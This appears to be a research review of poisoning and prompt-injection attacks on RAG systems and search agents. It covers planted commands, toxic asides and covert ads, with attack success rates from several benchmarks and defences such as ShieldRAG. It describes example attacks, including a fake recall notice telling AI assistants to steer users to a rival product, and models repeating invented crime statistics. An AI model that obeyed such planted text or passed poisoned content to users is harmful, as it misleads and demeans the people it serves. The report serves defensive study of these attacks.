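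Against the PoisonedRAG attack, one detection setting caught over 90% of poisoned document sets for nearly all of the six models tested. A balanced setting caught over 80%, with false alarms on about 13% of clean sets. False alarms rose to 39% on 17 clean sets in which several documents supported the correct answer.

This detector would miss the sneer about sleepless women because the sneer appears in only one passage and has no bearing on whether the tablet works, so it shouldn't push the model towards any particular answer. Filters that look for odd language would also miss it if the passage is well written. Xu and colleagues identify this as a general mismatch in RAG security, since recent poisoning attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus, while many defences still rely on planted text looking abnormal.

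### Why injection defences miss a toxic passage

Wang and colleagues sort defences against injection by whether they act on the text, the model or an agent's actions. None of the three types targets what makes a toxic passage harmful.

A text-level detector searches retrieved material for commands. The page with the sneer contains none, so even a perfect detector will let it through.

Other defences separate instructions from data, so that only the operator and the user can direct the model. Even if one of these defences worked perfectly, it would not stop the toxic passage in the page about the tablet. The model would treat the page purely as data, and a RAG system is supposed to answer from its data.

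Defences that restrict a system's actions can block a purchase or an email that the user did not request. They offer little protection against harmful wording in an answer, because answering is an action the user requested.

Some injection defences would reduce the influence of toxic passages by reducing the influence of all retrieved text. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and concluded that many look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress outside text, then fail on tasks that need it. Answering from documents is one such task. Xu and colleagues say that injection detection and better-aligned models can limit harmful behaviour once a passage has reached the generator, but that neither prevents corpus poisoning. Checks on who wrote a document and when it entered the corpus would help against planted text whether or not it contains a command.

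### The fake safety notice

Some planted text contains both a false claim and an instruction. Suppose a page falsely reports that the regulator has recalled a sleep tablet because of contamination, and adds that AI assistants must send users to a named replacement. A defence that deleted the injected instruction would leave the false report in place, and the assistant would probably still warn people off a safe product.

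The attacker could also address the instruction to consumers, telling them to stop taking the tablet and buy the replacement. Genuine recall notices contain similar instructions, which a good assistant should pass on. A detector that flags every instruction would therefore flag genuine safety warnings too, but one that ignores instructions to consumers would miss the fake notice.

Planted text can change what an agent does even if all the imperatives are removed. If the user has told an agent to reorder tablets every month unless there is a recall, a planted statement that there has been one is enough to stop the order. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent because the user has authorised the agent to act on what it finds. They built a benchmark around five types of these tasks because earlier benchmarks mostly used tasks that the prompt specified in full.

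Grammar is therefore a poor way to tell planted instructions from planted content. A better test is to delete whatever addresses the model and see how much of the harm remains. In the original notice, this removes the push towards the replacement but leaves the scare about contamination, so the page is partly injection and partly poisoning. The sneer about sleepless women contains nothing addressed to the model, so all of its harm remains.

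### One unreliable page among real search results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides the most direct comparison of planted commands with planted content. This benchmark tests search agents, which are language models that query a search engine and answer from the results. Dong and colleagues contrast these agents with RAG systems that use a curated private store, but a search agent is also a RAG system in the broad sense, with the open web as its corpus.

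The benchmark has 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, injected instructions and misinformation. Each case consists of a harmless question, a bad outcome, guidelines for a web page that might cause it, and a checklist for recognising it in an answer. OpenAI's o4-mini designed the cases, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the pages. When an agent ran its first search, the test software added the page after the real Google results, normally five. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4.1-mini, using the checklist, found the bad outcome in the answer. Each agent ran every case three times, for a total of 900 runs per agent.

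Dong and colleagues built agents with three designs. The simplest, which they call a search workflow, sends the user's exact words to Google and gives the results to the model. With tool calling, the model decides what to search for and whether to search again. The deep-research design splits the question into parts, searches for each, checks whether it has enough information and then writes a summary. They ran 17 models in the first two designs and five in the third.

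| Design and model | Advertising | Bias | Harmful advice | Injected instructions | Misinformation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search workflow** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.8% | 86.1% | 87.9% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 60.4% | 20.8% | 43.4% | 63.3% | 23.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 9.6% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 21.1% | 5.0% | 35.6% | 18.4% |
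| Average of 17 models | 65.3% | 62.3% | 58.8% | 55.3% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| **Tool calling** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0% | 73.3% | 75.6% | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 47.8% | 18.9% | 21.1% | 63.3% | 29.4% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 45.1% | 47.7% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 61.4% | 49.3% |

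*Attack success rates reported by Dong and colleagues; lower is safer.*

The choice of model mattered most. A single bad page, placed last, misled GPT-4.1-mini in 90.5% of runs in the simplest design, while it misled Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling in only 4.6%. The design also mattered, as GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell to 77.8% with tool calling and to 57.4% in the deep-research design, probably because further searches found sources that contradicted the page. But more searching does not guarantee a safer answer, since GPT-5-mini was misled more often in deep research (16.1%) than with tool calling (4.9%).

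GPT-5 with tool calling followed no injected instructions in 180 runs, but it failed in 13.3% of its runs on harmful advice and 8.3% of those on misinformation. The July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, showed the opposite pattern. It followed injected instructions in 63.3% of runs in both designs but produced the biased outcome in only about 20%. Resisting commands and judging content seem to be separate abilities, and a developer can improve one without the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling showed no such gap and did about equally well on injected instructions, advertising and bias.

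Results from deep research also suggest that planted content and planted instructions are different problems. For the five models tested in deep research, the average rate for injected instructions fell from 68% in the simplest design to 11% in deep research. The average fell less for bias, from 63% to 44%, and for misinformation, from 80% to 57%. This is probably because deep research passes the model's reply to another step that summarises it. In the published injection example, the planted line is an instruction to begin the reply with a certain string, which a summary has no reason to include. A summary is more likely to include a false statistic because it looks like a finding.

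The published injection example also shows that the injection column measures how often the system follows planted instructions, not how much harm results, since a stray string hurts nobody. A 5% rate in that column and a 5% rate for harmful advice would therefore not mean equal danger.

### How close the bias cases come to implicit toxicity

Bias is the closest of the five risks to the demeaning passages in SafeRAG's claim. In one published case, the user asks how violent crime rates compare between Black and white communities in the United States. The planted page looks like an official statistics portal and gives an inflated figure for the disparity in formal, neutral language. A run counts as a successful attack if the answer repeats the figure as official, with no caveat.

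In a similar case, the small model Qwen3-8B repeated an invented claim that Syrian refugees' rate of violent crime was 250% of the national average, and treated it as confirmed by a second source. GPT-5 replied that no authoritative national figure existed, cited research from other countries, and described the planted page as unverifiable.

These cases show that politely worded harm can pass through a generator, but they leave two gaps. First, the planted figures are false, so an agent that checks facts might catch them, but checking facts would not catch a sneer attached to true statements. Second, the published questions ask directly about crime in a particular group, so an answer has to deal with the harmful material somehow, whereas an answer to a question about a sleep tablet does not have to.

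### Recognising a bad source and discounting it

Dong and colleagues tested two defences on agents with the simplest design. Adding a reminder to the prompt that some websites might be unreliable had little effect. In the second defence, GPT-4.1-mini filtered out unreliable results before the agent read them. It caught 44.2% of the planted pages and roughly halved the attack success rate.

Those two numbers are consistent, because if the missed pages worked as well as before, removing 44.2% of the pages would lower the rate by about 44%. The filter mostly caught pages that were barely disguised. Nobody had told the page writer to be stealthy, so a careful attacker would presumably get more pages past the filter.

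GPT-4.1-mini was also the model that failed in 90.5% of runs as an agent. If it had discounted every page it could identify as bad when used as a filter, it should have failed in no more than about 56% of runs. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap, meaning that a model can identify a bad source when that is its whole task but still relies on the source when its task is to answer a question.

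A stronger model can repeat planted content and flag it as suspect in the same answer. When asked which energy bar had the best ratio of protein to sugar, GPT-5 named the planted brand and repeated its expert endorsements. Only afterward did it note that the review site read like promotional content, so a reader who stops at the first line would miss the warning.

OpenAI discloses only summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning, which Dong and colleagues obtained for 842 runs. The attack succeeded in 15% of the runs whose summaries discussed the credibility of sources (106 of 715), compared with 35% of the others (44 of 127). But explicit warnings about the planted page were not associated with fewer successful attacks. The attack succeeded in 19% of the runs whose summaries contained such a warning and in 14% of the others.

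Dong and colleagues also state that the attack succeeded in 151 of the 178 runs in which the model did not reflect on its search results. This is probably a mistake, because it implies 274 successes in all, while their other two counts of the same 842 runs both give 150. Swapping the successes and failures for those 178 runs would make the totals agree and remove the apparent benefit of reflection.

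With a toxic passage, failing to detect any problem may matter more than detecting one and failing to discount the passage. The planted pages had visible faults, such as invented institutes and untraceable figures. A credibility check would find much less wrong with a respectable page that contains one demeaning aside.

### From simulated pages to ordinary searches

The tests assume that a bad page already appears among the results, and they don't measure how often this happens. Dong and colleagues made two relevant observations of real search results.

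In the first, GPT-4.1 wrote one plausible question for each of 1,000 invented users, and Google's top ten results for these questions included 8,933 pages in total. GPT-4.1 judged 380 of them (4.3%) to be probable content farms, sites that publish shallow articles stuffed with keywords to attract search traffic. If these were spread evenly, about one question in five would have at least one in its top five results, but they probably cluster on certain topics. Content farms are not necessarily false or toxic, and the count depends on one model's judgement.

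Dong and colleagues put 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to Qwen3-8B with and without Google search. Searching changed only 46 answers. When they read these, they found that the model had mostly become more willing to accept risky or unproven treatments, often after retrieving anecdotal blogs. Nobody had planted those blogs for the experiment. However, the model has only 8 billion parameters and is probably easier to sway than the ones most people use.

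The success rates are not estimates of what ordinary users face, partly because Dong and colleagues kept a case only if its page misled an agent built on Qwen3-8B and the same agent avoided the bad outcome without the page. Getting 60 usable cases took 192 attempts for advertising but 883 for injected instructions. The average success rates for the two risks were similar even though it was much harder to devise a working case for injected instructions.

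The selection of test cases affects the strong models' results too. In a separate test with advertising cases, o4-mini failed in 49.7% of runs on cases that had misled only Qwen3-8B, and in 86.4% on cases that had also misled GPT-5-mini. The strong models' low failure rates on the main benchmark may partly reflect a test set built to mislead a weak model.

Other choices made the test milder. The planted page came last, and moving it to the top raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 90.5% to 94.6%. The page writer had no instruction to be persuasive, and adding one raised the success rate further.

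Using a language model as judge seems a smaller problem. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, and their labels matched GPT-4.1-mini's on 96% and 98% of them, about as often as they matched each other's. When five different models judged another 500 answers, the success rate ranged only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Without the planted page, the bad outcome appeared in 0.81% of runs on average. This comparison, which the fifth premise requires, shows that the planted pages caused nearly all the failures.

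All 17 models date from 2025. Dong and colleagues could not test commercial products such as ChatGPT's search, because their method requires control of the search tool. The rates for current systems could be much lower. The finding most likely to last is that a model can resist nearly all planted commands and still pass on planted content.

### What the research covers

Research on injection has paid little attention to toxic output. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on attacks published up to October 2025, 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect. In 30 of them, the attacker wants to corrupt what the system does, usually by giving it a different goal or action. In most of the others, the attacker wants to steal data or make the system reason for so long that it becomes useless. The attacker's goal is misinformation in one paper, on medical systems, and toxicity in none. A hijacked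 model could still produce toxic text, and Wang and colleagues left out papers on jailbreaking, where toxic output is a more common goal. They conclude that attackers now favour hijacking an agent's actions over "simple toxic generation".

Surveys of RAG security have no obvious category for toxicity. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by whether they corrupt answers, block them or expose private data. A planted sneer would count as corrupting answers, as would a wrong date or a false product claim, but a sneer already in the corpus would not count as an attack. Of the 15 evaluation studies they cover, they describe only SafeRAG as testing toxicity, though others deal with related harms such as clinical injury and unsafe output. Arzanipour and colleagues formalise a narrower set of threats: working out whether a document is in the corpus, extracting its contents, and poisoning.

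Liang and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they had found no dedicated study of toxicity in RAG. The survey by Xu and colleagues, which covers work up to April 2026, suggests that this gap had narrowed only slightly.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is further from this report's topic than its title suggests, because it uses "toxic" to mean factually false. In its running example, the attacker wants the system to say that Hugh Grant played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, when the actor was Greg Wise. The wrong answer is neither insulting nor promotional. The paper distinguishes its attack from both injection and jailbreaking because the planted document contains only statements.

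With one planted document per question, their attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 61–91% of questions, depending on the dataset and model. The retriever had little genuine text to choose from. For one dataset, the corpus held at most 127 of the original 2.7 million genuine passages. The experiment tested false facts in a very small corpus, so it does not estimate how often a demeaning or promotional passage would reach an answer.

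## Hateful and demeaning passages in the corpus

If the page about the herbal sleep tablet reaches the generator, the generator can copy the page's remark that women who complain of sleeplessness mostly want attention, and present it as fact. It can refuse to answer, which leaves the user with no information about the tablet. Or it can correct the passage by answering the question and either rejecting the remark or leaving it out.

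A generator passes demeaning content on to a reader only when it copies that content. Refusing does a different kind of harm, because anyone who can make a system refuse a question can keep the answer from everyone who asks it. Some of the main evidence on toxic text in a corpus comes from counts that combine copying and refusing, so it is hard to tell which the generators did.

### The RETRO study of 2023

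Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) reported the earliest relevant measurements in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* They rebuilt RETRO, a language model that looks up text while it writes. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. It uses the most recent chunk to find similar ones, called neighbours, in a database of 5.3 billion chunks, and draws on them to predict what comes next. For comparison, they trained a GPT model of the same design on the same text, without retrieval.

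The 1.5-billion-parameter versions of both models then continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test for toxic output. The toxicity probability, an estimate of how often a model produces toxic language, was 37% for GPT, 39–40% for RETRO with the training corpus as its database, and 35% for RETRO with Wikipedia. Neighbours from the training corpus had an average toxicity score of 0.177, and the text RETRO generated with them averaged 0.146. Neighbours from Wikipedia averaged 0.132.

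The change of database is better evidence of copying than the scores of 0.177 and 0.146, because the output became less toxic while the model and the prompts stayed the same. Both scores could be high without copying, since a toxic prompt tends to retrieve toxic neighbours and also to produce a toxic continuation.

The effect was small, however. Without any neighbours, GPT produced toxic text nearly as often as RETRO did, so most of the toxicity must have come from the prompts and the models' training. Retrieval raised the toxicity probability by 2 to 3 points for both toxic and harmless prompts, although Wang, Ping and colleagues say the increase was larger for toxic ones. They also tried a simple filter, which fetched five or ten neighbours and kept the two least toxic. It hardly helped, perhaps because the more distant neighbours were too unlike the prompt for RETRO to make much use of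 them.

RETRO learned to predict the next words using retrieved passages, and nothing in that training penalised it for copying their tone. The study also had it continue text rather than answer questions. Today's assistants have safety training, which should make them copy less, but their prompts also restrict them to the retrieved documents, which should make them copy more. The study therefore shows that a corpus can pass on some of its toxicity, but it does not estimate how often an assistant would repeat a demeaning remark.

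Safety-trained models can still copy toxic language from the prompt when the task is imitation. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which models wrote replies in the voice of real social media users. Toxicity emerged when the prompt included the user's own comments, but the models generally stayed within their safety constraints without them. Copying should be less common when someone asks about a sleep tablet, because they haven't asked the model to imitate the retrieved web page.

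### Planting toxic passages: the ShieldRAG experiments

Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *ShieldRAG* (AAAI 2026), ran the most direct test of toxic passages in a RAG corpus. They mainly tested a defence, but also measured what happens without it. They planted toxic passages amounting to 0.05% of the corpus and asked questions from seven datasets. Four contain ordinary questions (Natural Questions, SQuAD, MS MARCO and HotpotQA), one contains harmful requests (AdvBench), and two contain hate speech (HateXplain and ToxiGen).

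For the ordinary questions, the attacker wrote passages that the retriever was likely to return, without aiming for a particular answer. For the other three datasets, the attacker tied toxic passages to particular questions or topics.

The study reports two attack success rates (ASRs). The retrieval ASR is the share of questions for which at least one planted passage appears among the top results. The generation ASR is the share of answers that are harmful or refusals because of the planted text.

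| Questions from | Planted text ranked first | Planted text in top five | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 85.15% | 87.13% | 83.17% | 4.46% | 42.08% | 43.56% | 19.31% |
| SQuAD | 79.21% | 90.10% | 77.23% | 12.87% | 49.01% | 41.58% | 18.32% |
| MS MARCO | 58.42% | 67.33% | 60.40% | 6.44% | 11.39% | 22.28% | 6.44% |
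| HotpotQA | 95.05% | 99.01% | 86.14% | 3.96% | 45.05% | 16.83% | 10.89% |
| AdvBench | 65.31% | 83.67% | 65.31% | 0.00% | 4.08% | 8.16% | 8.16% |
| HateXplain | 17.35% | 32.66% | 20.41% | 8.16% | 3.06% | 2.04% | 1.02% |
| ToxiGen | 24.20% | 53.65% | 24.20% | 6.70% | 3.50% | 4.08% | 1.75% |

*Attack success rates without a defence, reported by Yang and colleagues. The first two columns of figures are for retrieval and the other five for generation.*

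Getting a toxic passage retrieved was often easy. On HotpotQA, planted text ranked first for 95% of questions, though it made up only one passage in 2,000. On ToxiGen it ranked first for 24%. This gap doesn't show that hateful text is harder to retrieve, because the attacks and the competing documents also differed. Both attacks used passages written specifically to be retrieved, unlike an ordinary demeaning remark on a web page.

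The planted passage affected some models' answers much more often than others'. On ToxiGen, the generation rate was 24.20% for Llama-3-8B but 1.75% for GPT-4o. If all of GPT-4o's failures came from questions where planted text ranked first, it failed on about 7% of those questions. The percentages fit a set of 343 questions, in which case 1.75% is only six answers, and GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be from about 0.8% to 3.8%.

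Toxic top passages can't account for all of Llama-3-8B's failures on HateXplain, where the model failed more often than planted text ranked first. On both ToxiGen and AdvBench, its failure rate exactly matches the share of questions for which planted text ranked first, which would fit a model that fails whenever the top passage is toxic.

### How ShieldRAG works

Yang and colleagues trained a retriever to rank passages by safety as well as relevance. It is hard to get enough toxic examples for this training because labelling them is slow and unpleasant work for people.

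The researchers began with a small set of toxic texts from BeaverTails, a labelled safety dataset. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a harmless text on the same topic with the opposite stance. In their example, a sentence that denies women a right becomes one that says women have equal rights with men. They then trained Llama-3-8B to turn the harmless texts back into the toxic ones, so that it could produce toxic versions of ordinary text and supply far more examples than the original set.

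Next they trained this generator against a safety scorer, a classifier that distinguishes toxic text from safe text. In each round, the generator produced new toxic examples and the scorer learned from them. The generator learned mostly from examples that the scorer recognised with only moderate confidence, which pushed it towards subtler text. Removing these repeated rounds made the finished system less robust.

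The final step puts relevance and safety into one model. A single encoder turns a question q and a document d into vectors **h**_q and **h**_d, and the system computes two scores from them:

u(q, d) = ⟨**h**_q, **h**_d⟩

s(d) = σ(g(**h**_d))

The relevance score u compares the two vectors, much as cosine similarity does. To compute the safety score s, a small neural network g processes the document's vector, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. One part of the loss trains the encoder to recognise unsafe documents, while another penalises it for ranking documents very differently from the original retriever. Without the second part, the encoder might learn to detect toxicity but become worse at finding answers.

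When a user asks a question, the system ranks documents by

S(q, d) = u(q, d) + λs(d)

where λ sets how much safety counts. Suppose a toxic passage has a relevance of 0.80 and a safety score of 0.1, and a clean passage has 0.75 and 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the toxic passage gets 0.82 and the clean one 0.93, so the clean one moves ahead despite being slightly less relevant.

This example assumes that a high s means safe, but the paper is inconsistent about that. In its description of training, the label 1 marks a safe document and s is a "predicted safety probability", which fits the plus sign in the formula. In its description of ranking, the system discards documents whose s "exceeds a toxicity threshold", and the same term is called "subtractive", as if a high s meant toxic. If a high s means safe, the discard rule would remove the safest documents, and if it means toxic, the plus sign would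 promote toxic ones. The printed safety loss also lacks the usual minus sign, so minimising it as written would train the scorer to make wrong predictions. These are probably errors in the write-up rather than the software, because neither version of the method could have produced the reported results.

With ShieldRAG, planted text ranked first for none of the ordinary questions, 1.75% of ToxiGen questions and 2.04% of HateXplain and AdvBench questions. The attack rate stayed near zero even when planted passages made up 2% of the corpus. TrustRAG, a defence designed to counter false facts, reduced the ToxiGen rate only from 24.20% to 17.20%.

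ShieldRAG did this without losing many useful documents. A genuine answer document ranked first for 28.57% of ToxiGen questions, compared with 27.70% before the attack. On AdvBench, the figure fell from 69.39% to 65.31%. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure the false-alarm rate, because a system could discard many harmless passages and still keep the ones that answer these questions.

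The safety score depends on the document, not the question, so an operator could compute it once, when indexing the corpus. But a history article that quotes a slur gets the same score whether the user is studying propaganda or looking for something else. A document with one demeaning aside may also be harder to recognise than a text that a generator has rewritten to be toxic throughout.

### Refusals counted as attacks

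Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model either repeats hateful claims or refuses to answer. Llama-3-8B's generation ASR of 24.20% could therefore consist entirely of refusals. Counting refusals makes sense for security, because a refusal deprives the user of an answer, but a refusal also means that the attack failed to get toxic text past the generator.

Other studies suggest that many of Llama's failures were refusals. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked models to perform tasks such as translating, summarising and explaining harmful texts. Llama-3-8B was the most resistant of nine models and almost never produced a harmful response to hateful text.

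Qwen2.5-7B shows the opposite pattern. It had the lowest attack rate, or tied with GPT-4o for the lowest, on all four sets of ordinary questions. Yet in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), it was the least safe of five small models when the retrieved documents contained the answer to a harmful question. A model that seldom refuses would produce both results. But Qwen2.5-7B failed more often than GPT-4o on the two hate speech datasets, so some of its failures there may well be copying.

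The loss of accuracy under attack is similarly ambiguous. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy fell from 42.20% to 9.41%, and GPT-4o's from 63.25% to 57.06%. But the planted passages also pushed genuine ones out of the results. On HotpotQA, the share of questions with a genuine answer document in first place fell from 46.53% to 2.97%. Harmless nonsense that ranked equally high might also have lowered accuracy, because the generator would have had to rely on what it learned in training, and smaller models do worse at this.

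Indira Saravanan and Fraser classify each response as a refusal for safety reasons, a refusal for lack of information, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. A language model assigned the labels, which matched human ones 85% of the time. In one example, Phi-4 refuses on ethical grounds to answer a question about causing fatal car accidents. When given irrelevant documents about gardening, it responds only that they don't contain the information. Both responses are harmless, but the second involves no judgement about the request.

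All 346 of their questions were harmful, so their results don't measure how a system responds to an innocent question. Only 33 of the questions concerned hate speech or hate crimes. The share of responses rated unsafe also depended on the judge. For hate speech questions, the safety classifier WildGuard flagged 25.0% of responses as unsafe, while LlamaGuard flagged 15.5% of the same responses.

In ShieldRAG, GPT-4o's harmful answers and refusals together came to 1.75% on ToxiGen, so its harmful answers alone can't have exceeded that rate, provided the judge recognised them all. ToxiGen consists mostly of implicitly toxic text, but ShieldRAG doesn't report results for implicit and explicit toxicity separately, so its rates don't show how much of the planted text was implicit. The paper's example of a toxic passage calls climate change a fake crisis and then swears at anyone who believes in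 it. Its example of a harmful answer leaves out the swearing but repeats the false claim.

### Hateful text in front of newer models

Chu and colleagues tested models as recent as the end of 2025. They collected 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories and combined each with nine harmless tasks. The user supplied the text, so the test involved no retrieval, but tasks such as summarising and explaining a document are close to what a RAG generator does.

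On average, each text in the hate category led to a harmful response in 1.38 of the nine tasks for GPT-5.2 and 1.88 for Gemini 3 Pro, or about 15% and 21% of tasks. The average was 0.25 for the much older GPT-4 Turbo, about 3%, and 0.02 for Llama-3-8B. Models still handled hate better than any other category, with an average of 0.88 across all the models tested, compared with 4.81 for graphic violence.

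The rise from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 may partly reflect a decision to refuse less. A museum or a content moderation team may need an accurate translation of a hateful leaflet, and Chu and colleagues count such a translation as harmful. Across all categories, translation led to harmful responses most often (51%), followed by summarising (40%) and explaining (35%). An assistant that explains a sexist article to a user who supplied it isn't necessarily endorsing it. But in a RAG answer, the user may never see the article, and may take the assistant's version as the answer to a neutral question.

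This study doesn't cover implicit toxicity either. Chu and colleagues kept only texts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful, and they used the same tool to classify the responses. In the 2023 experiment by Wen and colleagues, OpenAI's tool missed almost all of the implicitly toxic replies. Chu and colleagues would therefore probably have excluded such text from their dataset, and the tool might have classified a response that repeated it as harmless.

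Telling models to do a safety check substantially reduced harmful responses. External filters were less dependable. Mixing a harmful text with longer harmless text lowered the detection rates of four filters by at least 25 percentage points.

### Implicit hostility in long contexts and summaries

A generator must recognise a sneer before it can refuse or openly reject it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, 2025) tested recognition in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media and other online comments, numbered them, and asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to list the harmful ones.

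The models found explicit sentences more reliably than implicit ones. Adding harmless sentences made the models miss more of the harmful ones, and they usually did best when the harmful sentences came first. One 30-token sneer among five retrieved 800-token chunks would make up less than 1% of the context, which is close to the worst case in these results. The sentences were unrelated, so the test leaves out the surrounding argument that might make a sneer easier to notice or make it seem natural. The models were also small and had to search for toxicity, whereas a RAG generator has to answer a question.

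A model that fails to detect a hostile passage may still be affected by it. The closest evidence comes from a simulated online discussion in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). One agent was instructed to reply to a post either with hostility or constructively. GPT-4o-mini summarised the discussion, and agents with no instruction to be hostile continued it, using the summary and the message they were replying to.

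Every summary scored below 0.5 for toxicity, the usual threshold for flagging text. But messages written after a hostile start had an average toxicity of 0.141, compared with 0.001 after a constructive one. A summary can omit the insults and still describe the exchange as a fight, and the next agent may then write as though it were part of that fight.

Part of that effect came from the messages themselves, which the agents could also read. When the agents had only the summary, the difference fell from 0.140 to 0.097. Averaged over all later messages, it was about 0.012. With Llama-3.1-8B in place of GPT-4o-mini, the full setup gave a difference of only 0.015, with a standard error of 0.008, so the effect may depend heavily on the model.

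A discussion thread also encourages people to match each other's tone, unlike a question about a sleep tablet. Because the scoring tool had to detect the hostility in the later messages, much of it was probably explicit, and an output filter could catch it.

Cleaning hostile messages before summarising them reduced the difference to less than 0.001, but rewriting the finished summaries left it at 0.086. The operator of a RAG system that uses both a toxicity check and a compressor should therefore run the check first, while the offensive words are still there. Checking first wouldn't help with a passage that had no offensive words to begin with.

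### Correcting a passage without refusing

Some systems resist bad sources and remain useful. In the search-agent tests by Dong and colleagues, a language model scored each answer for helpfulness as well as safety. Agents built on GPT-5 scored well on both, so their low attack success rates weren't simply the result of refusing to answer. But none of these tests measured the effect of a demeaning aside on its own.

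The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has tried to measure how well commercial assistants correct antisemitic and extremist content. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats, scored by people and by AI. According to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, the chats ran from August to October 2025 and included requests to summarise documents. The overall scores were 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok.

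The ranking suggests that assistants differ widely in how well they challenge hateful ideas. The scores combine results from direct questions, long conversations and images with those from the document summaries, so they don't measure how often attacks on a corpus succeed. They also depend on ADL's view of what is antisemitic, which includes bias against Zionism, a contested subject.

A model can also correct text without the user knowing. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that replaced or removed sensitive material, or gave a "neutral" summary instead of the requested text. GPT-5 removed sections more often than the other models did. Removal would work well on the aside about sleepless women, since the user would get only the facts about the tablet.

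But the same habit can remove accurate information. One model was asked to reproduce the Wikipedia page on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault. It declined because the allegations could be defamatory and offered a neutral overview instead, without explaining what was not neutral about the page. A RAG system that did this with its sources would repeat fewer insults, but its users couldn't tell whether it had left out an insult or a fact they needed.

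## Covert advertising counted as toxicity

The toxicity trials in SafeRAG use soft ads, which are promotions worked into sentences from the news. They contain no sneers or slurs, because Liang and colleagues kept offensive content out of their dataset. The claim that implicit toxicity passes easily is based on these trials, which measure how often hidden advertising gets into an answer.

### Turning news into advertisements

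Liang and colleagues collected Chinese news from mid-August to late September 2024 on politics, finance, technology, culture and military affairs. For each news segment they selected, they used the language model DeepSeek to write a question and extract eight sentences that help answer it. They checked 110 of these sets by hand and kept 100. All are what, how or why questions, so a good answer needs several of the sentences. One example is why the Chinese currency had risen against the dollar since late August.

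For each question, annotators with a background in journalism picked the sentence that could most easily hide an advertisement. In direct insertion, they added a brand and left the rest of the sentence almost unchanged. For a question about currency, they credited a market forecast to a financial brand. In indirect insertion, they rewrote more of the sentence, for example to place the brand beside a government body. In one original sentence, a health official said the state had set up 13 national medical centres and 125 regional ones. In the altered version, the official said the government strongly supported an online health education platform.

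Both alterations add false facts to the passage, since the original forecast did not name the brand as its source and the official did not mention the platform. Anyone who compared these soft ads with the original articles could catch them. A page that praised a product accurately and concealed only who had paid for the praise would pass that check.

### Results at each stage

Liang and colleagues inserted the advertisement into the corpus, the retrieved passages or the filtered passages. In the last two cases, they put the ad first and dropped the lowest-ranked genuine passage. By default, each question had two passages, one of them planted. Ads inserted later in the pipeline reached the answer more often.

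The annotators also chose keywords for each advertisement, and the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the share of those keywords that appear in the answer. When checked against human judgement, the measure agreed 100% of the time. This is good evidence that it detects the advertisement, but an answer that named the brand and warned the reader about it would still count as a successful attack.

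| Generator | Attack failure rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM 6B | 0.27 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 63% |
| DeepSeek | 0.38 | 62% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.38 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.47 | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.47 | 53% |
| Baichuan 13B | 0.59 | 41% |

*Failure rates reported by Liang and colleagues for soft ads; the success rates follow from them.*

The average success rate is about 60%. With about 100 questions per model, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. GPT-4 does seem to repeat more advertisements than Baichuan 13B, but the difference between GPT-4 and ChatGLM 6B could easily be due to chance.

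Advertisement attacks succeeded most often against the smallest model. Liang and colleagues suggest that lighter models are safer than stronger ones, but they base this on scores added up over four kinds of attack. Some of the variation may come from answer length, since a model that repeats more of its sources will also repeat more brand names.

All eight models are now old, and newer ones may do better. In the search-agent tests by Dong and colleagues, advertising attacks on GPT-5 with tool calling almost never succeeded. But GPT-5 had about five genuine results to compare with the planted page and could search again, whereas a generator in SafeRAG typically had one genuine sentence and an instruction to answer only from the documents.

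The two filters in the study gave opposite results. One uses natural language inference, or deciding whether one text supports another. It prompts a language model to keep passages that at least partly support an answer and drop the rest. A news sentence containing an advertisement still supports the answer, and attacks failed about as often with this filter as with no filter.

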